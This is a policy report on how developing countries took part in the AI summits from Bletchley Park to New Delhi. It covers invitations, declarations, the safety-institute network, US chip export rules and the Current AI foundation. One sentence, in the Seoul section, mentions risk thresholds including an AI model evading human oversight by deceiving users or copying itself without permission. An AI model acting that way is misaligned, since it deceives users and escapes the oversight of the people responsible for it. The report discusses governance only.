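# Global South participation in the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

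## How the summits work and why their guest lists matter

The AI summits are international meetings where political leaders, ministers, technology companies and researchers discuss how governments should handle artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since then.

| Summit | Dates | Host |
|---|---|---|
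| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India |

Switzerland will host the fifth AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the next one in 2028.

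Much of the dispute over who attends these meetings concerns the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. No official list of these countries exists, so this report uses the closest equivalent, the membership of the Group of 77, a bloc in which more than 130 developing countries negotiate at the United Nations together with China. The group includes some rich states, such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia, and excludes Mexico and Turkey, which several authors count as part of the South. Other authors prefer the term Global Majority. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, use it for roughly the same countries and stress their history of economic marginalisation and racial classification.

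### What the host decides

The summit series has no founding treaty, no fixed membership and no permanent secretariat to keep records and track promises between meetings. The fullest account of how it runs is *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a policy memo that thirty researchers wrote shortly before the Paris summit with help from organisers of earlier summits. According to the memo, the host decides whom to invite and sets the agenda, and countries volunteer to host through an ad hoc process.

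The British government used these powers narrowly. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a briefing for the public, it promised "a small number of countries" and a limit of around 100 participants. It invited 27 countries and the European Union. India, by contrast, invited around 140 nations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit*. A short guest list can still include poorer countries. Only six of the EU's 27 member states had an invitation to Bletchley by early September 2023, as UKTN (2023) reported, while Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all received one.

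A summit's agenda can matter as much as its guest list. British officials confined Bletchley's mainly to the misuse of AI, for example to help carry out a biological or cyber attack, and the loss of control over advanced systems. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to domestic policy and to existing international processes, naming the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Few developing countries belong to any of these. A developing country mainly worried about bias or lost jobs therefore had little time to discuss them at the summit and, in most cases, no seat in the forums Britain named.

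Velasco and colleagues see a benefit in letting the host fit the summit to its own priorities. A government with that freedom will put its head of state or government behind the event, and that prestige helps its negotiators extract commitments from others. But the host's freedom also makes the summits less consistent. The main theme has followed the host's national priorities each time, and a country that attends one summit has no right to attend the next.

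Summit declarations are not binding. Governments endorse them, but parliaments do not ratify them, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. In the New Delhi Declaration (Ministry of External Affairs, India, 2026), the endorsing governments only "take note" of a charter on sharing AI resources, as a "voluntary and non-binding framework". In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Simon Chesterman (2026) gives another reason to doubt the value of a seat at the summits, which is that a few private companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards.

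Still, non-binding texts have had effects. Velasco and colleagues credit the first two summits with voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI and new government bodies to test AI models. They also point out that the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the summit commitments. Countries that attended the early summits had at least a chance to influence this work. Attendance alone doesn't show that they did, since involvement can range from watching to drafting. Okolo and Raji argue that real inclusion means helping to originate agreements, not just being invited to sign a finished text.

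### Restriction and access

Two aims compete for attention at every summit: controlling the risks of frontier AI and widening access to AI. The British government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, so a frontier model of 2023 is no longer one in 2026. Access means a country's practical ability to use, adapt or build AI, which depends on computing power, models, data and skills.

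Restrictions, meaning measures that limit who may build, obtain or release frontier AI or the chips it needs, can serve the first aim but get in the way of the second. For example, governments could agree to bar developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models, in order to keep them from people who want to do harm. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Under such a rule, a university in Nairobi could no longer download a leading model and adapt it to Swahili. It would have to pay a foreign company to use the model, on that company's terms.

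If governments instead required developers to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, the developers would do the work and pay for it. If the model passed, the university would get the same weights, perhaps some weeks later. Testing would become a restriction only if models that failed were withheld, or if small developers couldn't afford the tests. Much of the disagreement over whether "safety" harms development depends on which kind of rule people have in mind.

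Restrictions are also only one reason access is limited, and today probably not the main one. Okolo and Raji cite figures from 2024 showing that 37% of people in Africa and 27% in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. The United States has almost half of the world's data centres. Rejecting every restriction at a summit would not change these figures.

### Other forums, and the count of 118

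When the summits began, other international bodies were already working on AI, but few of their members came from the Global South. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has none. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy states, has 38 members. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post written for the Centre for the Governance of AI just before Bletchley, Sumaya Nur Adan counted four from the Global South: Mexico, Turkey, Colombia and Costa Rica. The Group of 77 rule excludes Mexico and Turkey but adds Chile, leaving three. Adan found five in the Global Partnership on AI, a 29-member group that France and Canada launched to promote responsible AI: Mexico, Turkey, Brazil, India and Senegal. Non-members can adhere to the OECD's AI principles, which others wrote, and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay have done so.

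The United Nations is at the other end, with 193 member states. Its own AI meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026 with people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The summits fall between the two types. Velasco and colleagues argue that they fill a gap because no other forum concentrates on the most capable systems.

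The best-known measure of who is missing comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that advised the Secretary-General. The group checked which countries had endorsed each of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none. The 118 include 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of 23 in Eastern Europe, and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states.

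The regional figures add to 118 and the full breakdown adds to 193, but the choice of sample limits what we can conclude from them. The seven initiatives are the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. Because the G7 statement is on the list, no more than seven countries could have been party to all the initiatives, so we can learn little from the fact that seven were. The experts also deliberately left out UN texts, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. The 118 countries were therefore absent from selective forums but not from all diplomacy on AI.

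Within those limits, the number is informative and reflects better on the summits than people who quote it usually notice. Six African countries were party to at least one initiative. Egypt adheres to the OECD principles, South Africa belongs to the G20, and Senegal joined the Global Partnership. The other three, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are counted because of Bletchley. The count is also out of date, because countries that had been party to none of the sampled initiatives, such as Bhutan, Fiji and the Gambia, have since endorsed the New Delhi text.

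### The argument over size

Adan set out the arguments for and against small forums before the first summit, and later writers have mostly refined her points. She gives three reasons why officials in rich countries like small forums. First, fewer and more similar parties agree faster. Second, the risk comes mostly from the handful of countries that host leading AI companies, all of them in the Global North except China, so an agreement among those few could remove much of the danger. Third, rules that begin in a small group can spread. She cites the EU's data protection law, which many other countries have copied, and the global minimum tax, which began in the OECD and G20 and grew to include more than 130 countries.

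The spread of rules is a weaker argument for a summit than it seems, because foreign companies follow EU data law to gain European customers, and a summit declaration offers no comparable incentive. Okolo and Raji also record complaints that the copied rules don't suit local norms and are hard for poorer states to enforce. The tax deal caused enough resentment that African governments won a vote in late 2023 to start work on a tax convention at the UN, where every state has a seat.

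Adan responds with five reasons to invite more countries. The most important is that AI capabilities spread. As development gets cheaper and knowledge travels, many countries will be able to do what only a few can do today. For some dangers, one country's failure is enough to expose everyone. Software that helps design biological weapons, for example, needs relatively little computing power, and a single country could fail to stop its publication. The claim that risk is concentrated may still be true today, but it will become less true as capabilities spread.

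Adan next argues that countries which take part early are more likely to stay committed, and that early texts can lock in a framing that later puts others off. In her example, poorer countries may see rules that stress the dangers of spreading technology as a brake on their development. She also warns that countries left out may join rival coalitions, and mentions China's Belt and Road investments and an AI study group in the BRICS bloc. This seems the weakest of her five arguments. It is an appeal to American and British interests, and attending a summit does not stop a country from joining another group. Brazil, India and China were all at Bletchley and all belonged to BRICS.

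The two remaining reasons are expertise and fairness. Workers in the Global South gather and label much of the data on which AI systems depend, and their governments face problems that are less common in rich countries. The fairness argument is that a model released in one country can spread misinformation or displace workers in any other, so the people affected should have a say. Someone who accepts this argument would want a wider guest list even if it made agreement slower, while the other four reasons depend on whether a wider list produces better results.

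Adan accepts that there is "a time and place for tight-knit discussions". She later co-wrote a thirty-author memo with Velasco and colleagues. It proposes a core group for advanced AI and a wider track for its benefits, though it notes that not every author agrees with every recommendation. So the disagreement is largely about timing, and whether those who join later will accept terms that a small group has already settled.

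As evidence that they refuse, Adan cites two failed treaties and says that both "seemingly faltered" because they shut countries out. The first was the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, an attempt by the OECD's members to write rules protecting foreign investors, which other countries could join afterwards. Talks began in 1995 and collapsed in 1998, when France withdrew. Developing countries did distrust the project, but Adan is right to hedge, because the negotiating governments were also divided over exemptions for culture and American sanctions on firms that did business with Cuba, and campaigners in rich countries had used a leaked draft to rally public opposition.

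The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement failed in a similar way. The United States, the EU, Japan and a few others, including Morocco and Mexico, negotiated it largely in secret between 2008 and 2010. China and India had no part in the talks and criticised the result at the World Trade Organization, but it was the European Parliament that rejected it, by 478 votes to 39 in July 2012, after street protests over internet freedom. The treaty needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ratified it. In both cases exclusion gave opponents a good argument, but voters and governments in rich countries were mainly responsible for the failure.

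A summit declaration cannot fail in this way, because no parliament has to approve it. Governments can only ignore it, which is harder to detect. The treaty is more like the summits in whom its rules were for. Much of the counterfeiting that worried the negotiators took place in countries that were not part of the talks, and the treaty could do little about it without them. Frontier AI in 2023 was different because most of the leading developers were in the United States, the United Kingdom and China, which all attended Bletchley. If Adan is right about diffusion, that difference shrinks every year, and her precedents fit the later summits better than the one she was writing about.

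## Bletchley and Seoul, 2023 to 2024: a small group and a focus on severe risks

Each of the first two summits had one session for ministers from nearly thirty countries and another for leaders from a much smaller group, and each session ended with its own text. The table shows the number of countries that endorsed each text, based on the lists in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), its *Safety Testing* (2023) and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The counts exclude the EU, which endorsed all four texts.

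| Text | Level | Countries | Global South | Africa | Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | Ministers | 28 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Statement on safety testing, 2 November 2023 | Leaders | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | Leaders | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Ministers | 27 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The twelve Global South countries at Bletchley were Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. That is a better share than the summit's reputation suggests, but ESG Investor, a trade publication, was also fair to call the developing world's presence "noticeably scant". The twelve are less than a tenth of the Group of 77 and far from typical of it. Chile, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Emirates are high-income countries, and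 Rwanda was the only low-income country of the twelve. The technology news site Condia pointed out that Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda ranked among the ten African governments best prepared for AI.

The leaders' session was much smaller. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States met with the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No government from Africa, Latin America or South Asia took part. The same ten countries endorsed the Seoul Declaration six months later, when the leaders met online.

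The ministers' list changed more. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but did not endorse the one in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. Attendance is harder to establish. The UK government's official list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes only 20 governments. Rwanda is the only African one, and none are from Latin America. The list omits eight signatories, including Kenya, Nigeria, Chile, Mexico and Indonesia. It may be incomplete, since the official programme mentions representatives of 30 countries at the ministers' session. If the list is complete, Kenya and Nigeria endorsed the text without joining the ministers' discussion of it.

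Several published accounts misreport who took part in the Seoul summit. Brazil and Ireland appear neither on the official list of participants nor among the signatories, although Velasco and colleagues write that Seoul brought together the same 28 participants as Bletchley. The Philippines attended, and both the Philippines and Indonesia endorsed the ministers' text, but *Glimpse from the Globe's Missing SEA(t)*, an essay on Southeast Asia and AI policy, describes Singapore as the region's only delegation. The essay's wider complaint about the region's weak position does hold for the leaders' session, where Singapore was the only Southeast Asian participant.

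According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, China had no opportunity to sign the Seoul Declaration, the leaders' text, because the hosts invited it only to the ministers' meeting. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, instead says that China refrained from signing. China could have signed the Ministerial Statement. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British hosts' closing press release, notes that its delegation took part in discussions on the day of the ministers' meeting.

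### What the governments agreed on risk and access

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in each country, including tools for testing models, while accepting that national approaches would differ.

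Only half a sentence, in one paragraph, addresses developing countries' capacity to use and build AI. The governments "welcome" policies that could help these countries with capacity building, which means developing the skills, institutions and infrastructure a country needs to use or govern AI. They "resolve" to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks. In diplomatic drafting, "resolve" states an intention, while "welcome" approves of something that others may or may not do.

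Participants had discussed access at more length than this. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mentions countries that lack the technology to develop AI but will still feel the effects of its use. Some participants ranked access to data and computing power among the most critical needs. No other government had to endorse the summary.

The leaders' statement contains a more useful promise, at least on paper. Governments would test frontier models before and after release and share the results with other countries where companies planned to deploy them, which could be valuable to a country that imports all its AI. But the leaders promised to share results only where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", and they gave importing countries no way to request them. They also said they would look to support testing capabilities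 with developing-country partners, again "as appropriate".

In Seoul the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the goals of the series, alongside safety. Ministers agreed to promote AI education, to strengthen joint research with developing countries and to encourage those countries to take part in discussions. They also recognised that tests need to account for different languages and cultures, but they set no budget, target or date for any of this.

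Ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone took precautions, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They gave two examples of abilities that might cross such a threshold: giving meaningful help to a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving users or copying itself without permission.

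In Seoul, ministers also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with UN Security Council Resolution 1540, according to each state's existing obligations, but they did not extend it to AI models or chips. The reference could still look like a step towards restriction, because the resolution obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups, partly through export controls on related materials. When the Council adopted it in 2004, India and Pakistan were among the countries that objected to a fifteen-member body legislating for the whole world.

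Neither summit's texts restrict any country's access to AI, though participants at Bletchley discussed going further. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which collects the roundtable chairs' summaries, reports that the group on loss of control thought greater restrictions on frontier development, or even a pause in parts of it, might be suitable. Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired that group. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired another, which was particularly worried that nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released. These concerns would be hard to describe as purely Western, although a chair's summary isn't a national position. Participants also discussed requiring developers to prove that a model is safe before deployment. The declaration included none of these ideas.

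The voluntary promises that companies made in Seoul could limit access if they led a company to withhold a model. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said the promises set thresholds beyond which companies "won't release their models". Withholding a model would affect users in the Global North as well as the South. The restriction that did affect a Global South country at the time was the American ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, which dates from October 2022, a year before the first summit.

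### China's appeal and the money for Africa

At Bletchley, China made the most direct case for access to AI. Its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, said that countries "regardless of their size and scale have equal rights to develop and use AI", as Reuters reported, and called for countries to share AI knowledge. The delegation also urged a larger role for developing countries in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

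Wu was repeating official policy. The text of the Global AI Governance Initiative, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains a nearly identical sentence about equal rights. China had launched the initiative two weeks earlier. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) quotes its opposition to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The chip ban gave China an obvious interest in this principle, though poorer countries might well benefit from it too. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration even though it contains no such right.

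On the first day of the summit, Britain announced an £80 million collaboration to widen access to AI, called AI for Development, with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners. Britain contributed £38 million, according to the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023). The plans included at least eight AI research labs at African universities, help for at least ten countries to write regulations, and AI tools for speakers of 46 African languages.

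*Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development*, from Canada's development research agency, IDRC, roughly confirms the total, giving a figure of 130 million Canadian dollars over five years, then worth a little under £80 million. It also shows that part of the money extended a programme that IDRC already ran in Africa with Sweden's aid agency.

The funding was modest, at about £16 million a year for a region of more than a billion people. Britain gave £100 million to its own new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Donors chose what to pay for, and endorsing the declaration gave a government no claim on the money. One of the partners, the American aid agency USAID, closed in 2025. Britain has continued with a successor programme on scientific research, which the Foreign Office describes in *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs*.

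### Criticism at the time

Much of the criticism of Bletchley concerned which harms it covered. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born researcher and adviser at the Mozilla Foundation, spoke at a side event on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, she argued that fears of human extinction have no scientific basis and help developers avoid responsibility for present harms. Chinasa T. Okolo, then at the Brookings Institution, attended the summit itself. She told Scientific American for *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that the main conversations left out the harm done to data labellers.

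Okolo's criticism is well supported. A post on LSE's blog described labellers in Kenya who earned less than two dollars an hour and had to look at disturbing content. Kenya endorsed the ministers' texts from both summits, yet none of the four texts mentions these workers. Birhane's claim goes further, but poor working conditions don't make severe risks any less real. The Bletchley roundtable on loss of control was also more careful than she implied. Its members agreed that the models of 2023 posed no existential risk, but found too little evidence to rule one out for future models. A separate roundtable dealt with threats to democracy, human rights and equality.

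Other critics objected to the guest list. Before the summit, more than 100 trade unions and civil society groups called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They said it excluded the workers and communities AI affects most, according to Computer Weekly. Eleven organisations that attended published their own letter criticising the focus on future risks over discrimination and lost jobs.

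Neither letter was specifically about the Global South, but the attendance records support a similar complaint about its representation. The UK government listed 46 academic and civil society bodies at Bletchley. Six were from Group of 77 countries or represented them: two from China, one each from Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Argentina, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. Seoul had nine such bodies, and the only two from the Global South were Chinese. The UK government also listed one Nigerian organisation, Rise Networks, among the companies at Bletchley. Rise Networks (2024) wrote afterwards that it had gone to contribute and to bring back ideas for Nigeria.

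African ministers were milder than the researchers. Nigeria's digital economy minister, Bosun Tijani, attended Bletchley and discussed it in a February 2024 interview with African Business, *Bosun Tijani* (2024). He said there were "serious safety issues that we can't compromise on", but that Africans "can't be too scared" of AI to use it for good. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, wanted African countries to produce AI as well as consume it. Her comment and a similar one from Kenya's minister, Eliud Owallo, appeared in the British announcement of the Africa funding, which was unlikely to include criticism. Still, all three governments later endorsed the risk thresholds in Seoul. They seem to have considered safety worth discussing, provided that they also got help building AI.

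Others wanted the next summits to change. *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (2024), from the London think tank Chatham House, urged the hosts to look beyond a "narrow but important" focus on safety. Young campaigners from the Global South, writing for Encode Justice (2025) shortly before the Paris summit, asked for a direct part in shaping the rules. They argued that rules made without people like them would miss what matters most to those the rules are meant to protect.

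### What the small group produced

Defenders of the early summits can point to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed in Seoul. The companies voluntarily promised to publish, before the Paris summit, how they would measure and manage the risks of their most advanced models. Most were American, but the signatories included Zhipu AI from China and two companies from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. None came from Africa, Latin America or South Asia, where no company was then building frontier models.

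These results may not have required a small group of governments. Companies from China and the Emirates signed even though their governments had no seat at the leaders' session. The most detailed text on severe risks came from the 27 countries at the ministers' session, not from the ten leaders. Speed is a better argument for a short list. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in the preparations, pointed out that organisers had put Bletchley together in ten weeks. Negotiating with 100 governments in that time would have been difficult.

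The other main result was a network of AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of Bletchley, and Japan, South Korea and Canada followed. In an annex to the Seoul Declaration, the ten countries and the EU agreed to work towards an international network through which institutes could share research, compare testing methods and exchange information about models.

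Kenya joined the network as its only African member at the first meeting, held in San Francisco in November 2024. The network was thus more open than the leaders' session that created it, which had not included Kenya. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the network would help countries share knowledge and avoid fragmented rules that could hold back innovation, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

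The membership has not grown since. In July 2026, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only Kenya and Singapore are from the Global South; China, India and Brazil are not members. The members have dropped "safety" from the network's name and now call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

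Kenya's influence inside the network is difficult to judge. Members completed their first joint guidance on testing in 2026, and AISI, the British institute, highlighted separate papers from the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes but mentioned none from Kenya. Kenya may still have contributed to the joint guidance, but the visible work came from countries with more money and staff.

### A core group for advanced AI

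In a memo written shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues propose making the division between a small group and a larger one permanent, with Track 1 for advanced AI and Track 2 for its public benefits. Besides making the usual case for small groups, they argue that countries with fewer resources already discuss broader AI questions in global institutions. They concede that a selective group would lose some legitimacy, and say that the summit series should address the needs of the Global South.

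They suggest admitting countries to Track 1 according to criteria such as AI capabilities, authority over leading developers, expert talent and regulation. Their provisional list has 15 countries and the EU: the ten countries from the leaders' sessions, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the Emirates. This group would have been more representative than the leaders' sessions but less so than the ministers' sessions. It includes only four of the twelve Global South countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration (China, India, Singapore and the Emirates) and no African or Latin American country, although Kenya already belonged to the institutes' network.

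Only Track 1 countries could host summits, and they would choose the hosts. They would also set the agenda on advanced AI, and the memo recommends concentrating political declarations on their track. Switzerland, which is not on the list either, could not have bid for the 2027 summit under these rules.

The criteria are also looser than they appear. Spain had no leading frontier developer, so it presumably qualifies through talent or regulation. The memo counts "developing regulatory frameworks" as a possible qualification, and Brazil's Senate had passed an AI bill in December 2024, so Brazil's case on that criterion is about as good as Spain's. The memo calls for periodic reviews of the criteria and the membership, which would give excluded countries a way in, but it doesn't say who would decide. If the existing members did, a country such as Brazil or Kenya would need the approval of the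 group that had left it out.

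## Paris, 2025: a wider meeting and a declaration the US and UK did not sign

France made India co-chair of the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and opened the meeting to far more countries than Britain or South Korea had. It sought one statement from all of them and did not adopt the two-track plan. The agenda also grew to include jobs, energy use and "public-interest AI", roughly meaning datasets, models and tools that serve the public and that anyone can use.

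### Who came and who signed

According to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants came from more than 100 countries. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, gave a slightly lower figure of "over 90 other countries". The participants included companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments, so the difference between the total and the number of signatories does not show that some forty governments refused to sign.

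The final list of signatories has 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, the African Union's executive body. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* gives the same total of 63. Lower figures come from earlier lists. The Élysée, the French president's office, published the French version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), on 11 February. It names 58 countries and the same two organisations, as does the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Some outlets therefore reported 58, among them The Brussels Times in *Paris Summit*. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* also mentions 60 signatories "so far". The Élysée had said that more countries might sign within hours, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters. By the next day the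 count was 61, as in AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025).

Eight of the 61 signatories to the Paris declaration are African, compared with three at Bletchley and Seoul, and five are Latin American, compared with two. Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa were among the newcomers. Brazil and China endorsed the declaration after not endorsing the Seoul texts.

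At least 19 signatories were from the Global South by the Group of 77 rule, up from twelve at Bletchley. Their share fell from 43% to about a third because all 27 EU members signed in Paris, while Britain had invited only six of them to Bletchley. Rwanda was the only low-income country among the first 58 signatories. The African Union Commission's signature gave the rest of the continent some representation, though it did not commit the union's 55 members individually.

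### What the signatories agreed

The first of the signatories' six priorities is "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides". Help for developing countries, which took up half a sentence in the Bletchley declaration, moved up to the second paragraph, where governments stress the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and supporting capacity building. They also want to avoid market concentration, and they cite the African Union's AI strategy alongside the work of the G7 and the OECD. As in Seoul, they set no budget, target or date for this help.

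The statement favours open AI models, provided they comply with each country's rules. This is a clear departure from Bletchley, where one roundtable worried that nobody can withdraw an open model after release. The change favours access, but the signatories did not discuss how to weigh access against that danger.

The signatories planned a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, but they again left out the data labellers whose treatment Okolo had raised after Bletchley. They also welcomed an observatory at the International Energy Agency that, Climate Action reported, would track AI's electricity demand.

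Governments also reaffirmed that they would start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel at the United Nations. This may be the declaration's most useful passage for countries outside the G7 and the OECD, since every state has a seat at the UN. UN members had already agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

Most participants had little chance to change the text at the summit. The Council of the European Union (2025) sent its delegations a draft under the same title on 7 February, three days before the meeting, and the final version is almost identical. The preparation was more open. Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describe a working group that they chaired for India and France. Over seven months, it brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies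 and ten civil society groups to map existing AI governance and its gaps. The February draft had a sentence about this kind of mapping, but the final text replaces it with a vaguer one that takes note of discussions in other forums.

### Why two governments refused

Britain gave two reasons for not signing. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported a government spokesperson's criticism that the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance. The spokesperson also said it paid too little attention to the harder questions of national security. According to Pineau and colleagues, the prime minister's spokesperson added that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest, but was joining other initiatives at the summit.

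The United States did not immediately explain its decision. AL24 News attributed both refusals to concerns about national interests and regulation, which fits Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris. Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. The two governments did not share a position, since Britain wanted more on security while Vance wanted governments to worry less about safety.

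Neither government publicly objected to wider access for the Global South. Britain was still paying for AI labs at African universities. Vance wanted other countries to use American AI and cautioned them against cheap technology from authoritarian states. But he was offering them access as customers, while the statement's passages on open models and market concentration are about reducing dependence on a few suppliers. Most of those suppliers are American, so Washington may have disliked these passages too, but there is no public evidence that they were the deciding reason it did not sign. Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, so they probably did not object to wider access itself.

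### The American chip rule

American export policy threatened access much more directly. On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that divided the world into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies, including Britain, France and Japan, could buy them with few limits. China, Russia and about twenty other places, mostly countries under American arms embargoes, could expect to be refused. Every other country faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips for 2025 to 2027, which its government could raise through an agreement with Washington. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, but not weights that developers had published.

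No member of the Group of 77 was in the top tier. Of the summit's co-chairs, France was in the top tier and India in the middle tier. Switzerland and most EU members, including Poland and Portugal, were also in the middle tier, so the division was not simply between North and South.

The cap would have mattered most to countries that planned very large data centres, such as India and the United Arab Emirates. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 chips a year without using any of its country's allowance, so a university in Nairobi would have run out of money long before it reached a legal limit. The rule still made national-scale purchases of computing power depend on American approval. The Paris statement does not mention export controls.

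The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. It argued that the tiers would burden American firms and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It promised a replacement, but turned instead to individual deals and export promotion. In May it also agreed to large data centre projects in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. An executive order in July 2025 created a programme to sell complete packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. Controls on China remained, though in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip case by case.

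This policy is close to what Vance offered in Paris. It removes the formal ranking of countries, which many governments in the South will welcome, but it favours countries that can pay for a data centre or have something else the US government wants. Most African countries have gained little from it so far, because a lack of money and electricity limited their purchases more than the tiers would have.

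### Current AI

The main new institution to come out of Paris was Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI. The statement names nine founding countries: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Five of them belong to the Group of 77, a far higher share than among the signatories. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, also counts nine supporting governments but includes Switzerland, which is not on the statement's list.

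Current AI started with $400 million from France, other governments, companies such as Google and Salesforce, and several philanthropic foundations. *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*, from the MacArthur Foundation, one of the funders, gives the same figure and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. Progress towards that goal has been slow, and after seventeen months Current AI apparently had little more than its opening sum. In July 2026, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that commitments had passed $400 million, including €100 million from France, and that the organisation had only just started spending.

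Martin Tisné, the French envoy who helped set up the foundation, told Kahn that the main obstacle to public-interest AI was data, not computing power. He expected many of the projects to create public datasets, often from information that governments hold but the public can't easily use. The foundation also planned to support small models for specific tasks, open-source tools and audits. Participants at Bletchley had ranked both data and computing power among the critical needs, so not everyone would agree with Tisné. Focusing on data does suit the foundation's budget, since a single large AI data centre can cost several billion dollars.

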